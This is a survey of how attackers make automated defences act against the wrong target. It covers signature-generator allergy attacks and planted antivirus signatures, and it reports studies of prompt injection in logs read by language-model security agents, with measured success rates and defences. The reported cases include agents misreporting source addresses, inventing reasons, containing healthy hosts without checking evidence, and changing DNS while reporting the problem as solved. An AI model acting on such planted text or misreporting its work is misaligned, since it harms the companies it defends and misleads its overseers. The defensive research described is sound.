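### Traffic that makes a filter block ordinary requests

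Some defences block content wherever it comes from, and an attacker can mislead them from a genuine address. In the early 2000s, researchers built systems to stop worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine faster than people can respond. These systems collect suspicious traffic, find a pattern in it, called a signature, and have a filter drop anything that matches.

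Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, made an automatic signature generator produce signatures that matched legitimate traffic. They called this an allergy attack because the defence reacts to something harmless.

Their main example was Autograph, a system that treats an outside machine as a scanner if too many of its connection attempts fail, since a worm typically tries many addresses that don't answer. Autograph then collects what the scanner sends over its successful connections, divides it into blocks of bytes, and makes signatures from the most common blocks. To reduce mistakes, it can keep a list of blocks from normal traffic that must not become signatures.

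An attacker can get a machine onto Autograph's list of scanners by making failed connections on purpose. The machine then connects normally and keeps sending an ordinary request for one of the company's web pages. Autograph treats this repeated content as a suspected worm, and the filter starts to drop that request from everyone.

If the list of normal blocks already covers the request, the attacker sends random pieces of the request instead. Autograph divides these pieces at different points than it would divide the complete request, so a new block may contain the end of one listed block and the beginning of the next, and match neither.

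Chung and Mok tested this harder version on requests for three University of Texas web pages, as Internet Explorer would send them. They first put blocks from all three requests, and from requests for five related pages, on the list of normal traffic. In each round, two attacking machines sent the same 30 random pieces, and each machine repeated each piece over 50 connections, for 3,000 connections per round. The researchers ran ten rounds for each combination of settings. Whenever the pieces were at least as long as Autograph's minimum block, at least eight of the ten rounds produced a signature that would block the target.

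The damage could spread well beyond the chosen page. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, while leaving other browsers unaffected. No real visitors lost access, because the researchers worked offline and fed Autograph recordings of their own attack traffic. The recordings left out the scans and worms that a live system would see at the same time. Chung and Mok argued that an attacker could overcome this extra traffic by using 20 machines and more repetitions, but they did not test it.

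Chung and Mok raised two objections to checking every new signature against normal traffic. The first was that the check would need a great deal of memory and time, a serious problem when trying to stop a fast worm. More powerful computers might reduce that problem, but they wouldn't help with the second, which is that an attacker can target traffic that doesn't exist yet. If a news site puts the date in the address of each page, the attacker can create a signature containing next week's date. The signature matches nothing in today's traffic, so it passes the check and then blocks the pages when they appear.

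They were also sceptical of asking several organisations to confirm a signature, because an attacker could send the same traffic to all of them. Having a person approve every signature would remove the speed that justified the automation, and they expected administrators given that task to turn the system off.

Chung and Mok traced the weakness to systems that ignore what each part of the suspicious traffic does. They argued that a system should make signatures only from the parts that perform the attack, and should confirm that those parts work. One system they examined, TaintCheck, uses taint tracking to notice when outside data takes control of a program. Its designers suggested making a signature from three bytes of the address the attacker wants the program to jump to. An attacker could launch a real attack in which those three bytes also appear in ordinary web requests. The alarm would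 be correct, but the signature would block ordinary users.

### Malware signatures planted in the victim's files

Antivirus products also use signatures, and they often delete or quarantine a file that contains one. This can help against malware, but many ordinary files contain text from outsiders. Bar and Cohen (2023), both of the security firm SafeBreach, showed in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* that an outsider could use such text to make security software delete a victim's own data.

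They started with malicious files that Microsoft Defender recognised and removed parts of them until only the part that triggered the detection remained. One result was just 15 characters long. They then looked for ways to get a signature into a file on someone else's machine. A web server records the User-Agent field of each request, so they put the signature there. The server wrote it to its log, and Defender deleted the log. (Addington's attacker uses the same field to pass an instruction to a language model.)

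Websites also store what visitors enter in forms. When Bar and Cohen (2024) registered on a test website with the signature as their username, the site saved the name in its database, and Defender deleted the database. They report that this worked with five widely used database systems. Their Black Hat Asia presentation, *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, also lists a failed login with the signature as the username, which led Defender to delete a Windows security log. An email with the signature in its subject line had a similar effect on a local mailbox.

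The programs that wrote these files were working normally, and the attacker didn't need an account on the victim's machine. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* says the attacker must first have access to the files or databases. For the remote attacks, submitting a form or sending a web request that the server records can be enough.

Kaspersky's product for Linux also deleted files, but other products were harder to exploit. AVG and Avast scanned only files with certain extensions, and Trend Micro's product reacted only if the signature was at the start of the file. The researchers say that products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which rely on machine learning, were not vulnerable to this method. That result concerns short planted signatures and doesn't show that those products always choose the right file. Dark Reading's *For Cyberattackers,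 Popular EDR Tools Can Turn into Destructive Data Wipers* reports that in 2022 Or Yair, also of SafeBreach, tested 11 products and could make six of them delete the wrong files, including one from SentinelOne. Yair exploited the delay between checking a file and deleting it, so the product could correctly detect one file and then delete another.

Bar and Cohen carried out these deletions in demonstrations and did not report a real victim. On a working system, losing a database could stop a business until it restored a backup. Losing a log could also remove evidence of the attack, including the request that contained the signature.

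Microsoft's first two patches didn't fully fix the problem. Bar and Cohen reported it in January 2023, and Microsoft released the first patch in April. It protected the Windows event log and several databases, but Defender still deleted MySQL databases that used an older storage format and the logs of common web servers. A second patch, in December, exempted files that appeared to have that older format. In January 2024, Bar and Cohen reported that a database with an unusually long record didn't qualify for the exemption, so Defender would still delete it. They also found that Defender would ignore a known malicious script if they disguised it as one of the exempt files.

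Microsoft replied that it had improved its detection, response and built-in exclusions, and that customers could configure Defender to take no automatic action. Kaspersky said that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability, but that the company was planning improvements. Quarantining suspicious files instead of deleting them would keep their contents recoverable, but a website still could not use a quarantined database.

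### How freely can an attacker set each identifier?

The table below starts with the identifiers that an outside attacker can set most freely. The last column shows what changes once the attacker has taken over one of the company's machines. Even an identifier near the bottom can be the wrong target, because an attacker who can't invent a value may still be able to choose an existing one.

An identity provider, the service that manages accounts and checks logins, gives each account an internal ID that an outsider can't normally change. But when someone enters the name svc-backup with a wrong password, the provider may look up the name and record the matching ID. The record then contains a genuine ID that the attacker chose by typing the name. An ID recorded after a successful login is better evidence, because whoever logged in had a working password or other means of access.

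A device ID is only as reliable as the endpoint agent's proof of which device it is running on. If the service accepts any ID that an agent sends, the ID is no more reliable than a hostname. The table assumes that each agent has its own secret key and that the service checks it.

| Identifier | What an outside attacker can set | What changes if the attacker controls a company host |
|---|---|---|
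| Forwarded-for header | Any text, unless a trusted proxy replaces the header | The attacker can send forged headers from inside. On a compromised proxy, the false values also appear to come from a trusted source. |
| Attempted username | Any text, including the name of a real account | The attacker can find real account names on the host, and the failed logins come from a company machine. |
| UDP source address | Almost any address, if the networks along the way let forged packets through | The attacker can forge internal addresses without crossing the outer router's filter. |
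| Hostname | Any name for the attacker's own machine, where a log accepts the name a client reports | With administrator rights, the attacker can rename the host or report another machine's name. |
| Domain resolution | Any address, for a domain the attacker controls | The attacker can change lookups on that host. Control of the company's DNS server extends this to other machines and domains. |
| Source address after a completed TCP handshake | Normally only an address where the attacker can receive replies, such as a rented server or a proxy | The attacker can connect from the host's real address. If the host is behind the gateway, servers see 192.0.2.1. |
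| Account ID issued by the identity provider | No invented ID, but a failed login may select a real one | The attacker may use saved passwords or open sessions, so successful activity appears under a real user's ID. |
| Device ID issued by the endpoint service | No ID of the attacker's choice without a device's key | Malicious activity appears under the host's correct ID. An attacker who steals the key may send false reports as that device, but not as another one. |

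## How do language-model agents choose containment targets under attack?

DenyHosts, Autograph and Microsoft Defender followed fixed rules, so an attacker who understood a rule could predict what it would block or delete. A language-model agent is harder to predict because it chooses the action and the target itself.

An agent can pick the wrong target for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. It may follow an instruction that the attacker planted, such as the order to isolate another machine in record C's program name. It may rely on a false record that contains no instruction, such as the forwarded_for value in record A. Or it may act too soon on records that are accurate but prove little. For example, it might isolate a database server because the infected machine WEB-12 contacts it every few seconds, even though that contact is part of WEB-12's normal work.

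### Acting before checking the target

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) uses a simulated intrusion to test whether agents contain the right targets. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to other machines, reaches the company's data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker, but fixed rules limit it to moves that fit the current stage. The defending agent has 15 steps in which to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate hosts, block domains and reset user accounts. Every scenario contains planted text meant to mislead the defender. The containment score depends on the agent's actions, not its final report.

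Barnes ran four leading models from late 2025 through 40 episodes each. The fourth column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes with any | Actions taken after fetching trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
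| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |

An episode counts as a wrong containment if the agent contained at least one wrong target, even if it also contained the right one. Agents often contained both. According to Barnes, every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted, but the models also contained healthy targets. They took roughly four wrong actions for every ten right ones.

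The trusted-evidence column gives the share of containment actions that the agent took after fetching a reliable record about that specific target. Isolating WEB-12 after reading only a suspicious email about it would not count toward this share. Three of the four models took most of their containment actions without first fetching such a record.

Much of Sonnet 4.5's advantage comes from acting less often, though it looks the most careful and Barnes describes it as partly calibrated. It hit a wrong target in 72 percent of the episodes in which it contained something, not far below GPT-5.2's 83 percent. It also waited more than twice as long as GPT-5.2 before its first containment, but it seldom used the extra steps to check the target. It had fetched trusted evidence before about the same share of its actions as GPT-5.2.

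A correct containment earned one point and a wrong one lost half a point, up to a limit, but an agent lost no points for letting the attacker continue. So the scores can't show whether Sonnet was right to contain nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes. The scoring didn't favour restraint much either, since DeepSeek had the highest average score and Sonnet the lowest. Barnes warns against using the total score alone to decide whether an agent is ready for real work.

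With 40 episodes per model, a figure such as 45 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The paper lists 20 evaluation scenarios at this level of difficulty but later refers to 40, so it is unclear whether the models were tested on some scenarios twice. The prompt named every containment tool and gave examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to act. The results are a warning about how agents can fail, but the models date from late 2025, so the failure rates are not estimates for current agents.

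The planted text accounts for less than half of the wrong containments. Barnes counted an injection as successful if a tool call contained something, such as a host name, that had appeared only in planted text. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in 0 to 7 percent of cases, and long or multilingual ones in 0 to 10 percent. Text written to sound like part of the security work succeeded in 15 to 25 percent. For each model, these three rates add up to less than half the rate of episodes with a wrong containment. The count would miss subtler influence, but it suggests that many of the mistakes came from haste.

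Protection against prompt injection would not prevent those hasty mistakes. The company could instead add a check outside the model that blocks isolation of a host until the agent has fetched a trusted record about it. The evidence check in PocketAgents is weaker because it accepts any target that appears in the telemetry. Training the model might also help, but an early attempt by Barnes with a small model didn't clearly help. After training, that model still took containment action against a wrong target in 70 percent of episodes.

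### Instructions that change what the agent reports

The protection that a TCP handshake gives to a source address is lost if a language model changes the address when it summarises the record.

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three such tests by a consultant on the firm's SpiderLabs team, using log entries from August 2025. In one, the username in a failed SSH login contained a request to replace the source address in any summary without mentioning the change. The log recorded the true address, but the model's summary gave the false one. In another, text in the username and domain of a failed Windows login led a different model to change the source address and workstation name. The break-in attempt then appeared to come from a payroll computer, and the model recommended investigating the false address.

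The consultant had expected Windows to limit the username to 20 characters, which would have left little room for an instruction. The event log kept all 120 characters that the consultant typed into each of the two fields. Microsoft decided that this did not need an immediate fix.

These were single demonstrations on models that LevelBlue did not name, so they show that the attack can work but not how often. They matter for containment because the summary was wrong even though the original record was right. If the attacker added similar text to the username in record B, the source field would still contain 203.0.113.7, but a response agent that worked from the summary could block 192.0.2.1 instead.

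The company can prevent this error by having ordinary code copy the address from the source field. The model would then choose which record to act on but never retype the address. An instruction could still make the model choose the wrong record or overlook the attack.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text makes a model overlook an attack. They generated log entries for attacks such as password guessing and database break-ins, and planted text in one field that an outsider could write to. They then asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested four styles of planted text against four levels of protection on all three tasks, with 120 malicious entries in each of the 48 combinations.

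Telling the model to ignore its instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. Falsely claiming to speak for a security administrator worked on 68 percent of entries when the prompt offered no protection, and on 15 percent when the prompt marked the fields as untrusted data. Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict, made the model omit or play down the attack in 96 percent of unprotected summaries. These summaries almost never labelled the entry harmless outright, so a monitor that looked only for that label would have missed nearly all successful manipulations.

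Pandey and Bhujang measured how often their model missed attacks. The model had no tools, and they didn't test whether similar text could make it accuse a healthy machine. An agent that recommends no action can still leave the attacker free to continue. Under the unprotected prompt, the same text imitating the end of a log led the model to give this kind of unsafe advice for 39 percent of entries.

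In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima demonstrated an attack on an agent that was investigating a compromised Windows computer through Velociraptor, a program that collects forensic evidence. The attacker had created a scheduled task and hidden an instruction in the task's settings. The attacker had also put a series of brackets before the instruction, which made Velociraptor's answer seem to end there. The agent reported Microsoft Edge's ordinary update task as malicious and invented reasons for this. If the agent had also been allowed to contain what it found, the attacker could have chosen the target.

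Nakajima didn't measure how often this worked. The talk's 800 trials tested an instruction to report that there was no threat, across four models and four ways of requesting the investigation. When the request was precise, with numbered steps and a fixed answer format, the attack succeeded in 12 percent of trials on one model and in none on the other three. With less formal requests, its success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

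Nakajima credits the fixed format for the low rates, but the precise request also told the agent what to look for, so the trials can't separate the two effects. When Pandey and Bhujang added a fixed format to a prompt that already marked the fields as untrusted, however, the false claim of authority got attacks labelled harmless more often, 33 percent of the time instead of 15. They imposed the format after the model had read the log and answered, so the false claim could already have affected its judgement by then.

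### When the same agent can read logs and change systems

In August 2026, the security startup Tenet demonstrated a group of attacks it calls Ghostjacking, in which agents with legitimate access to a company's systems follow instructions planted in the company's logs. In the main demonstration, the attacker sends a request containing instructions, and a Cloudflare firewall blocks the request and logs it. When someone later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent follows the instructions, changes the company's DNS settings so that its web and email traffic goes to the attacker, and reports the problem as solved.

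SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet's claim that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, a programming agent. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* adds that the agent was running Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the problem didn't end with the models of 2025. The rate may come from only ten attempts, and Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

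Tenet also used one AI session to attack another. Each refusal gave the attacking session clues about what wording the target might accept. A test with fixed wording may therefore underestimate an attacker who can try repeatedly, although a real attacker would not always see the agent's refusals.

The number of exposed companies is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) calls half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable. It also reports that 42 percent of those companies use Cloudflare and 48 percent use the monitoring service Datadog, but these figures don't show how many give an agent dangerous permissions. According to SC Media, Tenet found 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

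In another demonstration, the attacker sent a false error report to Sentry, a service that tracks software faults. Sentry's agent, Seer, presented the attacker's suggested repair as its own conclusion, and a programming agent relied on that conclusion and ran the attacker's program. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a similar failure when one CaMeL agent treated another agent's message as a trusted request.

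Ghostjacking changes DNS settings and runs programs rather than isolating machines. But a containment agent creates the same danger, because it also reads text written by attackers and can change the company's systems.

IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends that agents which read logs should not be able to change identity systems, DNS or production machines. This would have stopped the DNS attack, but it would also stop the agent from disabling svc-backup when an intruder really has taken over the account. For containment, the company could let one agent investigate and name a record, while separate code reads the target from a fixed field in that record and decides whether the action is allowed. That code would never read the instruction hidden elsewhere in the record. Tenet would have a person approve every command, which also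 works against injected instructions if the person checks the original record instead of the agent's summary.

### False explanations that look like useful evidence

An attacker may only need to offer the agent an answer that seems to complete its task, rather than tell it to abandon the task.

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. Their program, AIOpsDoom, explores a public website and sends it faulty requests. Each request contains a plausible explanation for a failure and a suggested repair that would make the system less secure. The website logs the resulting errors along with the attacker's text. These errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent's investigation. The agent then finds the attacker's text in the log, where it looks like a diagnosis.

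The researchers tested three applications, two types of agent, two language models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in about 90 percent of them. GPT-4o did so in 96 percent of its trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in 84 percent. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

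They also replaced the false explanations with ten common forms of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. None succeeded, although the agent and application were among the easiest to attack with a false explanation. In just over half of these runs, the agent recognised an attack and proposed a defence. Barnes and Pandey and Bhujang likewise found crude commands largely ineffective. A company that tests its agent only with such commands could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

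Products that look for prompt injection did little better. Pasquini and colleagues tried three detectors, of which two caught none of the false explanations and the third caught 15 percent. This makes sense if a detector looks for attempts to take over the model, because a log entry that explains a fault and suggests a repair looks much like what an agent is supposed to find. The attacker's text does contain advice, so obeying an instruction and believing a false record aren't entirely separate, but removing obvious commands would still leave the false diagnosis.

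Sometimes the agents made the attacker's false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the attacker blamed an outdated web server without giving its version. The agent looked up the correct version and included it in its report, so a reviewer would have seen an accurate detail about the company's own server next to the attacker's false explanation.

The applications had no real fault during the attacks, which probably made the agents easier to fool, because the attacker both caused the errors and supplied the most obvious explanation for them. The trials measured which repair the agent chose, not how much damage it did. Pasquini and colleagues expect the method to work against security agents but didn't test it on them. An equivalent attack on the company might fill WEB-12's log with errors and plant an explanation that the gateway at 192.0.2.1 was spreading the intrusion.

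### Removing the attacker's text

Pasquini and colleagues proposed AIOpsShield, a defence that removes text outsiders can control from telemetry before the agent reads it. Before using the agent, the company sends a unique marker through every public form and request that it can find. It then searches its telemetry for the marker and creates templates that identify the fields where it appears. AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders. A username might become User#12 everywhere it appears, so the agent can still tell when several records concern the same account.

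None of the earlier attacks succeeded against AIOpsShield. In 36 trials of repairing genuine faults, the agent succeeded 18 times without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it. But text from outsiders was of little use for these faults, which included a wrong port number and a missing database user. In a security investigation, that text may be the evidence. A web request that tries to break into a database can look ordinary once a placeholder has replaced its contents.

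The defence would treat the fields in records A and B differently. It would leave the peer address in record A visible, because an outsider can't put arbitrary text there. It should hide the forwarded_for value, but the automatic setup might miss it. The setup program changes headers that an ordinary browser sent while exploring the site, and browsers don't normally send that one. The company would probably have to add it to the test manually.

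In record B, the agent would see a placeholder instead of svc-backup. It could still notice 50 failed logins to one account. But disabling the account would require another program to turn the placeholder back into the name, and the attacker would still have chosen that name, as with the addresses that FIDES hides in variables.

AIOpsShield therefore works well against instructions and explanations in free text, if the setup finds all the fields. To catch a false identifier, the company needs to check it against its own network records.

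### Has such an attack caused a real outage?

None of these studies documents a real outage caused by an attacker who steered a language-model agent into containing the wrong target. Barnes, Pasquini and colleagues, and Nakajima used simulations or isolated systems. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests.

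There is evidence that malware authors have tried to influence models. Nakajima cites a sample, published by the security firm Check Point in 2025, that contained an instruction to report that no malware had been found. The instruction was meant to avoid detection, so the sample is better evidence for missed containment than for attacks on healthy machines.

Attacks that work in the laboratory may also not work on a company's systems, which can shorten, reformat or discard text before an agent sees it. In the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, the attack succeeded less often, 82 percent of the time, against an application that recorded the attacker's text only in encoded web addresses. Seymour's 2026 DEF CON poster, *Poisoning the SOC*, examines which attacker-written fields reach the agents in a large company's production system. It lists decoy investigations and attacker-directed tool calls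 among the possible effects.

An outage of this kind might be hard to recognise as an attack. Jeff Brown, an expert quoted by IANS, warns that companies may struggle to establish who is responsible when an agent acts with a person's credentials. If an agent blocked the gateway, the firewall's log would show an authorised change. To tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, investigators would have to find out which records the agent read before it acted and who wrote the text in them.

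## When may an identifier from untrusted evidence be trusted?

To block 203.0.113.7, the company has to endorse an address it knows only from the attacker's traffic. Endorsement changes the label on an address without checking the address, so the company could endorse 192.0.2.1 just as easily. Any protection has to come from conditions the company sets before the attack.

### Checked conversion

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) describes conditions for accepting untrusted input in business software. It divides a system's data into constrained items, whose correctness the system protects, and unconstrained items, which include whatever a user types in. Only certified programs may change constrained items. For every possible unconstrained input, a certified program must either convert the data into a valid constrained item or reject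 it. A bank's deposit program, for example, might change a balance only after checking that the account exists and that the amount is allowed.

In these terms, a firewall's block list is a constrained item and a log line is an unconstrained one. DenyHosts converted ordinary log lines into block-list entries correctly, but not the line that Cid wrote. Checking for a well-formed IP address wouldn't be enough, because 192.0.2.1 is well formed. The company has to define a valid block list, for instance as one that never contains the company's own gateway, and then make sure the program keeps the list valid whatever the log contains.

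Clark and Wilson also require that whoever certifies a program not be allowed to run it. For a containment agent, this suggests that the model proposing a block shouldn't be able to edit the rules that convert log data into targets.

### What the attacker may still influence

Later researchers asked whether an attacker can exploit a deliberate exception to an information-flow rule. Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 for programs that release some secret information on purpose. Suppose a payroll program publishes a department's average salary. An outsider who could cut the employee list down to one name would learn that person's salary. Declassification is robust if an attacker who can change untrusted data learns no more than one who only watches, so the attacker can't influence what the program releases or whether it releases anything.

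Many useful programs can't meet that standard. A login prompt reveals whether a password guess was right, and the guess comes from someone the system doesn't yet trust. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic therefore defined qualified robustness, under which an attacker may influence the release of information, but only through values the program has explicitly endorsed.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) limits endorsement with a rule called transparent endorsement, which stops attackers from getting a program to endorse data that they can't read. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a dishonest bidder might arrange to submit a rival's bid plus one without seeing the rival's bid. If the auctioneer endorses the result as an ordinary bid, the dishonest bidder always wins. Transparent endorsement prevents this because the bidder could not have read the resulting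 bid.

In containment, the company can't stop the attacker from influencing the peer address, but it can control which field it endorses. To keep the attacker from influencing that choice, trusted code should select the peer field in record A before any model reads the record. This is close to qualified robustness, because the attacker may affect the block only through the peer address.

Transparent endorsement is more relevant to record B, where the identity provider may add an account ID that the attacker has never seen. The company shouldn't treat that ID as evidence about who tried to log in, for the same reason as in the auction example.

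### Endorsement as a visible step in a program

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, their programming language for agents, partly because existing systems make exceptions hard to audit. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a system let a value through on purpose or by mistake. In LLMbda, the programmer has to write the exception out:

```
let address = endorse [] record.peer in
block_ip address
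```

The empty brackets stand for a label that is trusted and public. The address keeps its value, and its new integrity label is

```
integrity(result) = integrity(context) ⊔ integrity(target label)
```

The context is whatever caused this line of the program to run. If untrusted data caused it to run, the context and the result are both labeled U. Suppose an instruction in a log leads a model to write code that endorses 192.0.2.1. If the system has tracked the labels correctly, that code runs in an untrusted context and its endorsement has no effect.

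Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement in LLMbda cannot make secret data public, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses. They have no matching theorem for integrity, because the purpose of endorsement is to weaken integrity. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the company endorsed the right address.

The context rule also complicates containment, where the alarm that prompts the action usually comes from untrusted data. The company could write its program in two ways, given here in simplified notation:

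```
1  if endorse(alarm) then endorse(peer) else nothing
2  endorse(if alarm then peer else nothing)
```

Both programs produce the same result, but in program 1 the attacker's data determines whether the second endorsement happens. Program 2 always makes exactly one endorsement, which covers the alarm and the address together. Garby and colleagues use a similar pair to show that the difference can't be seen in the output. A reviewer therefore has to read the program, because testing won't reveal the difference.

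The proposed remedy is a second mark, E, which stays on every endorsed value and on everything derived from it. A wrapper around endorse rejects any value that already carries E. The wrapper would stop program 1, because anything the program reads after branching on the endorsed alarm inherits E. The design also forbids model-written code from using endorse without the wrapper.

The mark would also help with a slower kind of mistake. *One Gate Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on controls that check an agent's actions before they run, warns that a value admitted without independent corroboration can influence later decisions about trust. The paper compares this to SSH programs that remember a server's key from the first connection. The company would have the same problem if it added every blocked address to a list of known attackers and then trusted that list, because one wrong block would become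 evidence for the next. With the E mark, a rule could recognise that the entry on the list rests on an earlier endorsement and not on fresh evidence.

### How many bits can the attacker choose?

LLMbda and FIDES both limit what an attacker gains from an endorsement by restricting the endorsed value to a fixed set of possibilities. Choosing one of n possibilities conveys at most log₂ n bits. A quarantined model that sorts an email into one of eight categories can pass on at most three bits, too few to smuggle in an instruction. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues attach type information to the labels to support a similar exception.

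The LLMbda version endorses a value and then checks it against a list written into the program. If the value is on the list, the program continues with the trusted copy. If not, it gets back the original, which is still untrusted. The list has to be fixed in advance, because an attacker could add hosts to a list defined as "any host mentioned in this alert". Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the log₂ n limit to future work and note that this exception was switched off in the tests of FIDES.

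For the company, the limits would be:

| Decision | Possible values | Most the attacker can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to isolate WEB-12 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which of the company's machines to isolate | 4,096 | 12 bits |
| Which IPv4 address to block | about 4.3 billion | 32 bits |

The smallest of these can still do serious harm, since one bit is enough to take the public website offline. By contrast, suppose the company replaced its servers in the 4,096 possibilities with the same number of spare laptops. The choice would still carry 12 bits, but the worst result would be the loss of one laptop. If D is the set of permitted targets, then for a single decision

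```
information ≤ log₂ |D|
harm        ≤ the greatest harm from containing any one target in D
```

The information limit depends on how many targets D contains, and the harm limit depends on which ones. Harm also adds up over repeated decisions, so an attacker who wins 4,096 separate yes-or-no decisions can isolate every machine in the company.

The small-domain rule works well against smuggled text, which needs many bits, but gives little protection against a wrong target. The fixed list could still be useful if the company left out the machines it can't do without, which would turn the list into a target allowlist.

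### What endorsement gained and cost in tests

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. Randori's planner writes a program, including any endorsements, before it sees untrusted data. It first practises on invented data, so that errors caused by an attacker's text can't influence its corrections. The suite has 16 tasks with nine attacks on each, and the researchers ran everything three times. They also ran CaMeL with and without its tool policies.

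| Agent | Model | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 65% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75% | 63.4% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 60.2% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 56.2% | 0 of 432 |
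| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

The totals for CaMeL are smaller because some of its runs did not finish.

Removing endorsement lowered Randori's score on tasks without an attack by about 10 to 12 percentage points. With only 16 different tasks, each score has a margin of error of around 20 points, so the averages alone are weak evidence. But the cause of the drop is clear, because three of the tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and then act on its contents, which Randori can't do without endorsement.

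When the researchers switched on CaMeL's policies, the policies blocked every attack, but the share of tasks CaMeL completed fell by almost half. Randori did better than CaMeL with its own checks on, although part of that advantage may come from its tool policies, which Garby and colleagues say are less strict than CaMeL's.

The low number of successful attacks also needs careful interpretation, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. Those attacks generally fail whether or not anyone checks the labels. Both successful attacks on Randori came from just one of the other 47 combinations, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file with a false bill. That attack worked in two of GPT-5.2's three runs.

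This is also the combination most like containment. Paying whoever is named in a file and blocking whoever is named in a log both require the agent to take its target from untrusted data. So a score of 2 in 1,296 across the three models is weak evidence of how often an attacker could redirect a block.

Garby and colleagues argue that information-flow rules cannot settle whether an agent should trust the account number in a bill it was asked to pay. An account number has too many possible values for the small-domain rule, and its label doesn't show whether the bill is real. The user's request to pay according to the file justifies trusting the number. For automatic containment, the company would have to give that permission in advance, in a written rule specifying which part of a record may name a target.

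### Taking targets only from parsed fields

Nguyen (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for agents that control firewalls and endpoint agents. The paper calls the danger actuator hijacking, where an actuator is the component that carries out an action. The attacker has no access to the security team's systems and can only cause activity on a monitored machine, as any intruder does. The attacker tries to get text from the resulting logs to trigger a harmful action, such as blocking the defender's own network.

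Nguyen calls the remedy provenance-bound actuator gating. It requires every argument of a privileged action to come from a trusted field that a parser has extracted and tagged with its source. Arguments may never come from the model's own prose, so this rule would have kept the altered addresses in LevelBlue's summaries from reaching a firewall.

Nguyen tested the idea on a working detection and response system that passed logs to a language model and carried out the model's decisions at a firewall. The tests covered eight scenarios in four categories of attack. Without the defence, the attacker hijacked the system in three scenarios. In one, the system blocked the network gateway, which is what the attacker in record A is trying to achieve. With the full defence, no hijack led to an action.

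Nguyen describes this as a case study of one model in one deployment. Even if the eight scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in eight would be compatible with a true attack success rate of around 30 percent. Nguyen also withholds the details of the attack text to prevent misuse, which makes the study harder to repeat. The study is stronger evidence that hijacking can reach a real firewall than that the defence will hold against an attacker who studies it.

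### A parser can copy a forged address correctly

This approach is weak mainly because a parser can correctly extract a false value. In record A, forwarded_for is a separate, properly named field, and no model has processed its contents. If the company lists it as a trusted field, the gate will let the gateway's address through.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) measured a similar failure in a different kind of gate, which hides a dangerous tool from an agent unless the system's stored state contains an authorisation to use it. No injected instruction succeeded when the authorisations were genuine. In 240 further trials, the attacker's text also wrote a false authorisation into the state. The gate opened and the attacks succeeded 25 percent of the time, the same rate as against a method that ignored each tool's risk. The paper concludes that anyone deploying such a gate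 should concentrate on where the authorisation came from.

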